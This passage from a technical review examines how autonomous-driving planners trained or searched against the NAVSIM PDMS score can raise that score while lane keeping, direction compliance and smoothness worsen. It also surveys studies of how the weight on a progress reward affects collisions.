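Searching for longer can make the result worse. On a small validation set, iPad's EPDMS peaked after five rounds of search and then declined. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the imperfect match between the scorer's ratings and the true score. Some of the mismatch may be unrelated to danger, since DrivoR's scorer does not model extended comfort.

The choice of scorer mattered far more. Xu and colleagues repeated the search with scorers from GTRS-A and SparseDriveV2, which had been trained to rate only a fixed vocabulary. They also used each scorer to re-rank the planner's existing candidates.

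| Method | iPad, EPDMS | DrivoR, EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 34.7 | 54.6 |
| Re-rank with GTRS-A's scorer | 34.5 | 38.2 |
| Search with GTRS-A's scorer | 23.9 | 24.7 |
| Re-rank with SparseDriveV2's scorer | 30.3 | 39.0 |
| Search with SparseDriveV2's scorer | 34.6 | 40.1 |
| Search with DrivoR's scorer | 49.8 | 56.3 |

Re-ranking iPad's candidates with GTRS-A's scorer barely lowered iPad's score, but searching with the same scorer lowered it by nearly 11 points. An ordinary ranking test would not have revealed this weakness. SparseDriveV2's scorer did slightly better in search than in re-ranking, so a search does not always magnify a scorer's errors. Xu and colleagues suggest that DrivoR's scorer remained reliable because it had trained on freely generated trajectories.

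Two safeguards brought DrivoR's results with the weaker scorers back to 54.2 and 54.8, about the same as the planner alone. One stopped the search when the scorer's confidence in the best candidates fell below 80 per cent of its starting value. The other accepted the new trajectory only if the planner's own scorer also rated it higher, much like Rao and colleagues' joint selection.

Scores can also fall in individual scenes when the average rises. Across DrivoR, Hydra-MDP and iPad, TOAD lowered the score in 18 to 28 per cent of scenes on the first version of NAVSIM. Most of these losses were small drops in progress that didn't affect safety, but 2 to 4 per cent of scenes lost more than a tenth of the maximum score. In those scenes, the most common severe failures involved following too closely or crossing traffic.

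### Better scorers and larger pools

A scorer that makes fewer mistakes can let a planner drive both faster and more safely. Yao and colleagues' oracle results suggest this, since choosing correctly among the top four candidates improved every safety component as well as progress. To capture some of that gain, their planner, DriveSuprim, scores 8,192 candidates, keeps the best 256, and scores those again with a network trained to tell similar trajectories apart. It also softens the pass-or-fail training labels, so that a tiny change in a trajectory doesn't completely reverse its label.

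With a large image network (ViT-L), DriveSuprim scored higher than Hydra-MDP on collisions (98.6 against 98.4), drivable area (98.6 against 97.7), time to collision (95.5 against 94.5) and EP (91.3 against 85.0). With a much smaller network (ResNet34), its EP was 8 points higher than Hydra-MDP's and its PDMS 3.4 points higher, even though it scored lower on collisions (97.8 against 98.3) and time to collision (93.6 against 94.6). The selection effect would produce this pattern, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the two planners also differ in training data and camera views.

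Larger candidate pools can also help. Doubling Hydra-MDP's vocabulary from 4,096 to 8,192 raised its PDMS from 82.6 to 83.0, with gains of 0.1 to 0.2 points on collisions, drivable area, time to collision and progress. Ang and colleagues' planner scored 90.8 generating one trajectory at a time, and a separate version choosing among 64 proposals scored 92.6. The added candidates here came from recorded driving or from the planner itself, whereas most of those in Rao and colleagues' experiment came from a search against the scorer.

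## What changes when a planner is trained on the score

When a planner chooses among fixed candidates, a flaw in the score affects only which one it picks. Training on the score also changes which trajectories the planner proposes. Zhu and colleagues compared released planners before and after such training. Every planner scored higher afterwards, but most got worse at something the score doesn't measure. Three also drove far worse than before when the simulator carried out their plans in a different way.

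### Reinforcement fine-tuning

*ReflectDrive-2* (2026) follows a common recipe. Its planner first learns from recorded driving, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it with PDMS as the reward. One method for this second stage, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no critic and judges each trajectory against others from the same scene:

1. The planner samples several trajectories for a recorded scene.
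2. The simulator scores each one.
3. Training subtracts the group's average score from each trajectory's score.
4. Trajectories above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

Suppose the planner samples four trajectories for the left turn. Waiting scores 0.583, creeping forward scores 0.639, one early turn scores 1, and another early turn clips the oncoming car and scores 0. The average is 0.556, so the trajectories differ from it by +0.03, +0.08, +0.44 and −0.56. Training strongly favours the clean early turn over waiting, which scored only slightly above average.

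Over many scenes that look alike to the planner, plain averaging makes early turns more common than waiting if fewer than 41.7 per cent of the early turns end in a crash. The break-even risk is the same when PDMS selects a trajectory directly.

The standard form of GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can raise the break-even risk. Suppose a cautious plan scores 0.917, and a bolder one scores 0.958 if it succeeds and 0 if it crashes. Compared with the cautious plan, the bolder one gains 0.042 by succeeding and loses 0.917 by crashing. If a group contains only these two kinds of plan, and the bold ones all succeed or all crash together, the division makes the gain and the loss the same size. Training then favours the bolder plan at any crash risk below 50 per cent, whereas without the division the limit is 4.3 per cent. Real groups contain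 a wider mix of scores, which weakens the effect. Some planners avoid it. Plan-R1, a planner for nuPlan, multiplies the differences by a fixed number instead.

Many teams also limit how far training can move the planner from human driving. Plan-R1 is penalized for departing from its imitation-trained version, and the planner Qwen-Drive earns extra reward for staying close to the recorded human trajectory.

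### The same planners before and after

Zhu and colleagues ran six pairs of released checkpoints (saved versions of a network) on NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, rather than training planners themselves. Each pair has one checkpoint from before training on a score and one from after. Four pairs come from planners built on vision-language models (Qwen-Drive, NoRD and two sizes of ReCogDrive). In the fifth pair, GTRS-Dense, the later version learned to predict scores instead of learning from an expert. The sixth compares DiffusionDrive with its successor, which uses reinforcement learning.

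The table includes two measures that PDMS leaves out, driving direction and lane keeping. It also includes heading jitter, which adds up how abruptly the planned direction changes from one half-second to the next.

| Planner | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
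| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| GTRS-Dense | 89.3 → 90.3 | 98.5 → 98.1 | 87.5 → 86.6 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

ReCogDrive-2B gained 4.2 points of PDMS while its lane keeping fell by nearly 6 points and its jitter more than tripled. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with EPDMS, which includes direction and lane keeping, the gain shrank to 1.9 points. The remaining gain means training also improved things that both scores measure. The small changes in Qwen-Drive's direction score and GTRS-Dense's jitter could be due to chance.

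The gains held up less well under NAVSIM's official two-stage test, where planners also have to plan from artificial camera views. On its 450 difficult scenes, the two sizes of ReCogDrive, along with Qwen-Drive, had gained between 6.3 and 10.5 points of PDMS in the ordinary test. In the two-stage test, their EPDMS changed by −0.8, −0.8 and +0.3, none clearly different from zero. All three stayed on the road more often, but their consecutive plans were much less consistent. That lowered the extended comfort term by 30 to 56 percentage points, which took about 4 to 7 points off the weighted average. NoRD, however, gained 7.9 points in the two-stage test.

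### Driving against traffic at no cost

Zhu and colleagues identify three reasons a score can fail to reflect a change in driving. The score can omit the behaviour, a threshold can treat very different behaviour as equal, or the simulated controller can smooth out the difference before scoring.

They tested omission with pairs of trajectories that differed almost only in whether they followed the direction of traffic. One trajectory followed the centre of the route, and the other had the same speed profile but ran 1.75 or 3.5 metres to one side, in a lane for oncoming traffic. They kept only pairs where both trajectories passed the collision and drivable-area gates, had identical results on time to collision and comfort, and differed by less than 0.1 metres in progress. They also checked each lane's direction on the map, since NAVSIM includes scenes from Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

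This left 42 pairs from 37 scenes. The wrong-way trajectories covered an average of 8.80 metres against traffic, yet the average difference in PDMS was 0.002 points out of 100. Making direction a weighted term with a weight of 5 would have lowered the wrong-way trajectories' scores by 27.8 points, and making it a gate would have lowered them by 79.7.

The test shows that the formula has a gap, which NAVSIM's designers knew about, but not that planners drive this way. The falls in direction compliance after training are much smaller, at 1.3 points for ReCogDrive-2B, though they are consistent with the gap.

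TOAD, which searches for higher-scoring trajectories while the car drives, provides a second test because it leaves the planner's network unchanged. On the 450 difficult scenes, the trajectory with the highest predicted PDMS gained 0.8 points of actual PDMS after one round of search, but its direction compliance fell from 94 to 91 per cent. TOAD's penalties and acceptance rule prevented much of this fall in the trajectory it finally chose, which had 93.1 per cent compliance after ten rounds. Direction compliance rose slightly with the version of TOAD that searches for a high EPDMS, which includes direction in the score. That version also differs in its other weights and its checkpoint, so scoring direction may not be the only reason.

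### What thresholds and the controller hide

Almost every plan passes NAVSIM's comfort check. Zhu and colleagues found 410 failures in 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14 per cent. No plan can fail the limit on sideways acceleration, one of six in the check, because the simulated car's motion model always gives zero for it.

A check that nearly every plan passes does not reward a planner for driving more smoothly. DiffusionDrive's successor generates 800 candidates per scene, and in 274 of the 450 difficult scenes, several of them tied for the highest PDMS. An average of 147 candidates tied in each of those scenes, from nearly straight plans to ones that swerved repeatedly.

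Plan-R1 shows that a planner can become rougher during training without losing points. After reinforcement learning, the planner's average peak jerk along the direction of travel rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ in nuPlan's non-reactive traffic and from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³ in reactive traffic, while the comfort pass rate barely changed. These peaks are far below the limit of about 4 m/s³, so passengers would hardly be in danger.

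When Zhu and colleagues replaced the comfort threshold with each of three continuous scores, the newer of the two DiffusionDrive versions still kept between 65 and 98 per cent of its lead. They did not run the same test on time to collision, where a threshold matters more directly for safety.

NAVSIM scores the motion of a simulated car as its controller follows the plan, not the plan itself. The car cannot reproduce every sudden change, so training can change the plan more than the scored motion. ReCogDrive-2B's average peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² after training, but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². For Qwen-Drive, the planned peak more than doubled, from 0.67 to 1.65 m/s², while the simulated car's fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28 m/s².

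After training on the score, some of ReCogDrive-2B's plans contain movements that no driver would make. In 522 of the 12,146 test scenes, its plan moved the car forward in the first half-second and back by more than 5 centimetres in the next. Before this training, that happened in 14 scenes.

To see how much of this affects the score, Zhu and colleagues edited the plans and rescored them. Smoothing the positions in the newer DiffusionDrive's plans removed at least 70 per cent of the heading jitter and changed PDMS by less than one point. Evening out the speeds in Qwen-Drive's plans nearly halved their sharpest speed change, and PDMS fell by 0.02 points.

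Zhu and colleagues accept that a benchmark isn't flawed because its controller handles rough plans well. A real car also has a controller, and its passengers feel the car's motion rather than the plan. Rough plans become a problem if the real car's controller follows them more closely than the simulated one did.

### When the simulator follows the plan exactly

Zhu and colleagues tested that possibility in a closed-loop simulator from *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The simulator builds a three-dimensional model of a recorded scene, so it can render what the cameras would see wherever the planner takes the car. Each drive lasts four seconds, and the planner replans every half-second. The test used 288 scenes in which another planner had failed.

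The plans were carried out in two ways. One used NAVSIM's tracking controller and simplified car model. The other, called playback, set the car's position and speed to those the plan gave for half a second later. Each planner's first plan was the same under both methods, and the other cars followed their recorded motion. The table gives PDMS before training and the change after training or, for TOAD, after adding search.

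| Planner | Controller: before | Change | Playback: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 58.0 | +21.8 | 68.8 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 62.8 | +15.8 | 69.0 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 | +13.6 | 78.7 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 | +18.6 | 51.6 | +15.6 |
| TOAD | 84.3 | +7.3 | 76.1 | +9.3 |

Training reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 under the controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 under playback. Its collision component under playback fell from 96 to 75.

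The problem builds up as the planner replans. When Zhu and colleagues kept the trained Qwen-Drive's first plan fixed for the whole drive, switching from the controller to playback changed its score by only half a point. When the planner could replan, each new plan tended to cancel the slowdown in the previous one.

Suppose a plan has the car travelling at 6 m/s in half a second and slowing to 5.5 m/s half a second after that. Under playback, the car reaches exactly 6 m/s and the planner makes a new plan. If the new plan sets the next speed at 7.7 m/s instead of 5.5, the car speeds up by 1.7 m/s. This can happen again half a second later, so the car may keep accelerating even if every plan includes a slowdown.

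In an earlier set of playback drives, 82.6 per cent of the trained Qwen-Drive's plans included a slowdown between half a second and one second ahead, but the next plan raised the planned speed for that same moment by an average of 2.18 m/s. In 196 of 287 scenes, all seven revisions raised the planned speed. Before training, revisions lowered it by an average of 0.26 m/s, and only one scene had seven upward revisions.

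In one of these scenes, the planner trained on the score approached a junction at 4.9 m/s, reached 17.1 m/s within four seconds and left the road. The imitation-trained version stopped, then continued, and after 12 seconds had reached nearly the same place at 3.3 m/s, still on the road. Zhu and colleagues chose this scene from 19 that showed a strong reversal, so it is a better example of the failure than of an average drive.

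The upward revisions persisted under the controller. They averaged 0.58 m/s after training, compared with an average reduction of 0.06 m/s before. But the simulated car responded to them more gradually, and the trained planner drove better overall.

Neither method models a real car exactly, but the controller result is probably closer to real driving because playback can impose speed changes that a car would struggle to make. The reversal is still a serious warning, because a different vehicle may respond to the same plans more sharply than the simulated car in training. The same three planners also lost 18 to 36 points in the earlier playback drives with reactive traffic, so the reversal doesn't depend on traffic that ignores the planner's car. All these drives were short and came from scenes chosen for their difficulty, and Zhu and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over to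 real roads.

### How much of this comes from rewarding progress

Zhu and colleagues did not retrain any planner with a different progress weight, so their experiments cannot isolate the effect of rewarding progress. Even a rise in reported progress is ambiguous. PDMS gives a plan no credit for distance if it fails a gate, so average EP is

average EP = share of plans that pass the gates × average EP of those plans

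Average EP can therefore rise because the planner goes further or because it fails less often. NoRD's EP rose by 9.1 points after training, almost entirely because it failed less often. The share of its plans that passed the gates rose from 81.7 to 92.3 per cent, while EP among those plans hardly changed, from 84.6 to 84.7. Its plans also became 0.16 m/s slower and 0.66 metres shorter, so the higher EP does not mean that training made NoRD more assertive.

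Qwen-Drive's pass rate rose from 94.9 to 96.8 per cent, and its EP among passing plans rose from 86.5 to 87.6. The second increase accounts for roughly 0.4 of its 2.6-point gain in PDMS, so most of the gain came from passing more checks. In the playback drives, Qwen-Drive's EP fell from 68 to 40 even though the car went faster, because so many drives ended in a collision or off the road.

ReCogDrive-2B is the study's clearest case of training that increased progress, and it had no measurable increase in collisions. On the artificial views in the two-stage test, its EP rose by 6.1 points, while its results on the collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision checks each changed by half a point or less.

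The declines in direction and lane keeping have several possible causes. Crossing the centre line might gain distance by shortening a bend, but it could also help a car avoid a parked vehicle or stay clear of the road edge. PDMS rewards all of these. High planned speeds in the next second might help a simulated car that is slow to respond cover more ground, in which case the progress reward would help explain the playback failures. No experiment has tested this explanation, and the simulated Qwen-Drive did not accelerate harder after training.

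Comparing planners with different rewards gives only weak evidence about whether progress is responsible. Qwen-Drive's reward gave progress a weight of 6 and time to collision a weight of 4, compared with 5 each in PDMS. With these weights, the break-even risk for increasing EP from 0.8 to 0.9 is 5.3 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent under PDMS. Qwen-Drive had the largest loss under playback, as one would expect if progress were responsible, but it had the smallest increase in jitter of the three planners that reversed.

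Plan-R1's reward gave progress only a tenth of the total weight, so the break-even risk for the same increase is 1 per cent. After training, the planner's progress score in nuPlan's non-reactive traffic rose from 90.8 to 92.3 and its road compliance score from 94.2 to 98.4, with no reliable change in collisions. A planner can evidently make more progress without much reward for it, perhaps because better driving also removes needless delays.

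NoRD is the strongest evidence against blaming the reward alone. It was trained on the same PDMS reward as ReCogDrive, but its direction, lane keeping and jitter all improved, and its gains remained in playback. NoRD can only choose from a fixed list of trajectories derived from human driving, so it cannot produce a plan that jerks forward and back. This restriction may explain the difference, although Zhu and colleagues did not test this by removing the list.

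NoRD also had more obvious mistakes to fix. Even after training, it scored 84.6, which is lower than the scores ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive started with. Its result therefore shows that training on PDMS can improve driving, but it is weaker evidence about the effect on a planner that already scores well, where further gains have to come from elsewhere, including from behaviour that the score measures badly.

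### Results from other teams

*World Engine* is mainly a method for training planners on rare, dangerous situations, but its results also provide a partly independent check. It starts with one imitation-trained planner and continues training it on different data. The reward uses the same gates and 5, 5 and 2 weights as PDMS, but its time-to-collision threshold is slightly stricter, at one second. The paper tests each resulting version in open loop on ordinary scenes and in closed loop on the 288 difficult ones. A closed-loop drive succeeds if the car neither crashes nor leaves the road.

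| Further training | Open-loop PDMS | Closed-loop success (%) | Closed-loop EP | Closed-loop PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 73.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary recordings | 87.7 | 69.6 | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Recordings of rare events | 88.5 | 73.4 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Replays of artificial rare events | 82.6 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| The planner's own simulated drives | 88.5 | 78.0 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
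| Own drives with generated traffic | 89.0 | 88.9 | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Training on ordinary recordings raised open-loop PDMS by 2 points, but in closed loop the planner failed more often and made more progress. If EP counts failed drives as zero, as it does in NAVSIM, dividing it by the success rate gives the progress in successful drives, which rose from about 63 to 73 per cent of the human driver's distance. The planner seems to have become more aggressive and less safe, but it succeeded in only about 12 fewer of the 288 scenes, a difference that chance could explain.

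The last two rows suggest that training traffic, as well as the weights, affects how boldly a planner drives. With the reward formula unchanged, adding generated traffic, including cars made to cut into the planner's path, raised the success rate by 11 percentage points and lowered EP by 9. By the same calculation, progress in successful drives fell from 73 to 54 per cent. A planner that meets more dangerous drivers in training loses more reward by driving boldly, so the same weights can produce more cautious driving.

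*World Engine* also reports that weighting progress and time to collision equally helped to prevent the car from stopping indefinitely or accelerating through near misses. It does not give measurements for this comparison.

These results are somewhat uncertain because of how the simulator handles plans. The paper describes a tracking controller, but Zhu and colleagues found that the released code uses playback. That choice strongly affected ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive, so it might also affect the ranking of training methods.

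The team also applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, which had learned from 80,000 hours of driving. In Huawei's closed-loop simulations, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5 per cent, and collisions with moving road users in common situations fell by 13.2 per cent. These are substantial improvements for a reward that includes progress, but all six measures in the comparison concern safety, so they don't show whether the car also drove more slowly. In a road test over about 200 km in Shanghai, the system required one safety intervention before the extra training and none after it, but that distance is much too short to compare crash risks.

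Other work supports training on states that the planner reaches by its own driving. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that most of this second-stage training still uses recorded states, where the planner never has to recover from its own mistakes. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and found that its gains came mainly from examples in which the car corrected its own sideways errors. Without those examples, the planner's performance fell close to what it had reached by training on recordings. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions and more completed scenarios after closed-loop training, though the company ran the test itself, in its own simulator.

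These findings are compatible with the strong correlation Wang and colleagues found between PDMS and closed-loop driving scores. Their eight planners differed in design and training, so the correlation shows that better planners tend to score higher on both tests. Raising a single planner's PDMS may still not improve its closed-loop driving by a similar amount.

*DriveZero* (2026) is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can increase progress at little cost to safety. Its planner, which reads true positions instead of camera images, reached an EP of 91.5, compared with 87.5 for the human drivers. It scored 99.8 on collisions and 99.9 on drivable area, where the humans scored 100. A camera-based planner that learned from it reached an EP of 92.5 and scored above 99 on both collisions and drivable area. The camera-based planner also led the paper's closed-loop comparison in HUGSIM,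 where it had not been trained. The remaining safety gap is small, but the first planner's collision score of 99.8 means it had at least 24 at-fault collisions in NAVSIM's 12,146 four-second scenes, and the human drivers had none.

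## What happens to risk when the progress weight is changed

Zhu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the progress reward, because training changed so much else about their planners. A direct test changes the progress term and leaves the rest of the score alone. Several recent papers include such a test, usually as a side experiment to justify their choice of reward. Removing the progress term makes cars cover less ground, as expected, but the effect on collisions ranges from a fourfold fall to a doubling. Designers have long assumed they could predict the effect of changing the progress term. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), for example, states that the weight on a car's desired speed determines how aggressive or conservative its driving will be.

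### Training with and without progress

ZTRS, the cautious planner that gained the most progress from TOAD's search, learns without copying human drivers. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave it a fixed list of 16,384 trajectories. They scored every trajectory with the EPDMS rules for each training scene and trained the planner to favour those that scored above average, as in GRPO.

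The planner was trained with each of three versions of the reward and tested on NAVSIM's ordinary scenes. The safety-only version includes time to collision and lane keeping as well as the four gates.

| Reward | Collision component | TTC | EP | History comfort | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 98.6 | 96.3 | 63.3 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 97.8 | 83.8 | 96.0 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
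| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 97.0 | 84.1 | 98.2 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

Adding progress raised EP by 20.5 points. The collision component fell by 0.2 points, or about 24 more serious at-fault collisions in 12,146 scenes, which could easily be chance. The share of plans that passed the time-to-collision check rose by 1.5 points, or about 180 scenes, so the planner became safer on that measure. Li, Chang and colleagues do not explain the rise. Adding progress may have made the car hesitate less in intersections, so that it spent less time in the path of crossing traffic, which replays its recorded motion and won't slow down.

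Adding comfort to the reward lowered the collision component by a further 0.6 points and the time-to-collision component by 0.8 points, while EP hardly changed. A reward for smooth driving may discourage the hard braking that avoids some collisions.

Just over half of the improvement in the weighted average between the first two rows came from progress. Most of the rest came from comfort, even though the reward did not yet include it. Under a safety-only reward, many slow trajectories tie for the best score, so little keeps the planner's choices similar from one moment to the next, whereas a progress term breaks those ties.

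Progress can also change a lot when its weight stays the same. When Li, Chang and colleagues removed an extra penalty for inconsistent plans in another test, EP rose from 84.1 to 89.3 and the collision component fell from 97.8 to 97.5. Retraining with a different random seed changed EPDMS by only 0.2 points, but that figure doesn't show how much the collision component varies between training runs.

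### Removing progress in closed loop

In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on collisions. Their method, CLRE, adjusts an existing planner's plan to reduce a cost. The cost falls with forward progress and rises when the car strays from the original plan or comes near the predicted positions of other road users. CLRE produces several candidates, rejects any that it predicts will come within 5 centimetres of another road user, and follows the lowest-cost candidate that remains.

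They drove the first 36 Bench2Drive routes with and without the progress term, using VAD as the original planner.

| | With progress | Without progress |
|---|---|---|
| Route completion (%) | 75.2 | 57.6 |
| Mean speed (m/s) | 2.43 | 1.64 |
| Collisions | 10 | 2 |
| Collisions per km | 3.18 | 0.79 |
| Driving score | 63.6 | 53.1 |

These rates imply that the car drove about 3.1 km with the progress term and 2.5 km without it. With the term, the car had eight more collisions, but its driving score still rose by 10 points because it completed more of its routes. There were only twelve collisions in total, so a difference this large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the true rates per kilometre were equal.

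Hu and colleagues warn that a stalled car may never reach the dangerous part of a route. Dividing collisions by distance does not correct for this, because each Bench2Drive route concentrates its danger in one place. But exposure seems to be only part of the explanation. Without the progress term, the car completed 15 routes, so it met at least 15 dangerous situations. It had two collisions, or at most 13 per 100 situations. With the term, it met at most 36 dangerous situations, one per route, and had ten collisions, or at least 28 per 100. This comparison could still be misleading if the car without the term stalled mainly on the harder routes, which seems likely.

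Across all 220 routes, CLRE as a whole raised VAD's route completion from 55.7 to 71.5 per cent and cut collisions from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. The clearance check accounts for some of the drop in collisions. When Hu and colleagues removed the check on the 36 routes, the distance driven stayed almost the same, but collisions rose from 10 to 17.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite effect in *PerlAD*. Their planner learns to choose paths by copying an expert driving program in the CARLA simulator and to choose speeds by reinforcement learning. On ten Bench2Drive routes, adding a progress reward cut collisions from 0.21 to 0.09 per 100 metres and raised the driving score from 67.3 to 74.0. The share of fully successful routes stayed at 40 per cent.

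At roughly 150 metres per route, those rates amount to about three collisions without the progress reward and one with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate would also fall if the car drove further with the same number of collisions.

The progress term in PerlAD is also very small. The reward subtracts 30 points for hitting a vehicle and 50 for hitting a pedestrian, while completing the planned path earns 1 point. The planner receives that point only at the end of a two-second simulation, when discounting has reduced it to about 0.14.

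PerlAD's reward already encouraged the car to move without the progress term, because it penalised the distance between the car and where the expert program's car was at the same moment. If the expert drove at 5 m/s and the planner's car stayed still, this penalty would add up to about 32 points over two seconds, taking the distance in metres at each step, which is more than 200 times the largest possible reward for progress. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about what happens when a progress reward is added for a car that otherwise has no reason to move.

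### Raising and lowering the weight

Removing a term is a crude test, since few designers would consider a weight of zero. *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (2025) varied the weights of its planner, WoTE, over a hundredfold range. WoTE predicts several rewards for each candidate and combines them using four weights. One weight applies to similarity with human driving, two apply to collisions and drivable area, and the fourth applies to progress, time to collision and comfort together. This fits the arrangement in Hydra-MDP.

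| Setting | Collision component | Drivable area | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth weight 0.1 | 97.9 | 94.6 | 93.1 | 79.5 | 85.3 |
| Default (fourth weight 1) | 98.0 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 79.9 | 85.6 |
| Fourth weight 10 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| Default, with the imitation weight cut from 0.1 to 0.01 | 97.7 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 79.8 | 85.4 |

The paper concludes that the planner is robust to these weights, and PDMS barely changes, but its components change more. Raising the fourth weight from 1 to 10 increased PDMS by only 0.1 points and EP by 0.9 points, while about 130 more plans failed the time-to-collision check and the collision component fell by 0.3 points.

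That extra risk may come entirely from copying human drivers less closely, rather than from rewarding progress. Only the ratios between the weights affect which candidate wins, so multiplying the fourth weight by ten has the same effect as dividing the other three, including the imitation weight, by ten. In the last row of the table, only the imitation weight is reduced, and the collision and time-to-collision scores fall by the same amount without any gain in progress.

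If WoTE does use Hydra-MDP's formula, these settings greatly change how much predicted collision risk a gain in progress can offset. At the lowest value of the fourth weight, raising predicted EP from 0.8 to 0.9 offsets a predicted collision risk of 0.9 per cent. At the default it offsets 8.5 per cent, and at the highest value 59 per cent. Yet the collision component stayed between 97.7 and 98.0, so few scenes can have included a faster candidate with an intermediate predicted risk.

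*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that changing the weights mattered little. Its planner, BIBeR, predicts five possible paths for each nearby road user, then repeatedly adjusts how likely each path is, given what the planner's car might do. For example, it may predict that the driver behind will brake if the car changes lanes. On a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios, varying the weights for progress, comfort and collisions had "only a minor effect" on the overall score. Removing a term had a larger effect, and removing progress lowered the score most. On lane changes in dense traffic, removing the collision terms hurt performance more than it had on the first set.

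These results cover only the overall score, so they do not show whether collisions and progress changed in opposite directions. The team also kept the weights in proportions it considered reasonable. BIBeR's default settings may explain why modest changes would do little. Full forward progress is worth about 0.17 points, while colliding with one of the five paths predicted for another car initially subtracts 0.3. The progress weight would have to rise by about 75 per cent before forward progress could outweigh that one collision.

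The order in which BIBeR revises its predictions had a much larger effect. BIBeR tends to expect others to adapt to it when it considers its own car first, and does more of the adapting itself when it considers its own car last. The overall score fell substantially when its own car came last. A planner's assumptions about who will give way can therefore affect its performance more than its reward weights do.

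A separate test of BIBeR does report the components. Before the first revision, the planner picks a very cautious trajectory. The table shows how its driving on ordinary nuPlan scenarios changed once it began applying the reward.

| Revisions | Collision component | TTC | EP | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 47.0 | 61.9 |
| 1 | 98.0 | 94.6 | 86.7 | 89.9 |
| 10 | 98.9 | 95.0 | 87.1 | 90.9 |

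The percentages are out of 280 scenarios, so time-to-collision failures rose from 7 to 14 after ten revisions, while progress nearly doubled. The change in the collision component is equivalent to one extra collision. These changes are a useful measure of what separates a timid planner from a normal one, but they don't test the progress weight, because the planner begins applying the whole reward at once.

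In a narrower test of CLRE's weights, Hu and colleagues took 41,858 planning decisions, multiplied one weight at a time by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and checked whether the same candidate still had the lowest cost. Halving the progress weight changed the lowest-cost candidate in 31 per cent of decisions, more than for any of the other five weights they tested. They did not drive the car with the new weights in this test, so there are no collision results from it.

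The winning trajectory can change without noticeably changing how the car drives. Giving CLRE's optimiser twice as many steps changed the winner in 52 per cent of decisions, but typically moved the first point the car would drive to by only 14 millimetres. The 31 per cent figure shows that progress strongly influences the ranking, but not whether the car would drive faster or closer to others.

*Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trained a policy to avoid an obstacle while the car's rear wheels are sliding, and retrained it for each change in the weights. With the usual weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for progress, the policy succeeds in 81.8 per cent of attempts. Halving the progress weight lowered the success rate, as did raising the safety weight to 1.2. The paper attributes this to too much caution, which stops the car from completing the manoeuvre.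 That is plausible in an emergency where the car has to keep moving to regain control, but with 100 test episodes per policy, each success rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

### One network with adjustable weights

Retraining a planner for every weight takes a lot of compute, and two training runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the weight. Reward-conditioned policies, such as Gigaflow's, avoid both problems. During training, each simulated driver gets its own randomly chosen weights, which the network receives as an input. A designer can later set these weights to choose a driving style. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* and *TerraTransfer* (2026) also use this method.

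Sisask and colleagues keep the waypoint reward fixed and vary the collision penalty, which also changes the trade-off between progress and risk. A driver with a collision weight of 0.1 loses 0.2 points for hitting another vehicle at 10 m/s, less than the 0.25 points it gains for reaching one more waypoint. They report that the weights produce the intended variety of driving styles, from drivers who give up almost anything to avoid collisions to drivers who largely ignore them.

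In their simulator, sweeping the driver's collision weight can also change when a drive ends, because a vehicle collision ends it only if the weight is at least 0.5. Raising the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 barely changes the penalty, but a car that collides now also loses every waypoint it had yet to reach. A sudden improvement in safety at that point would be weak evidence about the effect of the weight itself.

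*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward-conditioned policy to repair the policy's own failures. Most failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts, in which the car keeps giving way or gets stuck. CounterPlay restores the simulation exactly as it was at a moment before the failure, then tries again with five driving styles from cautious to aggressive. The other drivers keep their own styles and react to the car. Each attempt uses the same random draws, which reduces differences due to luck.

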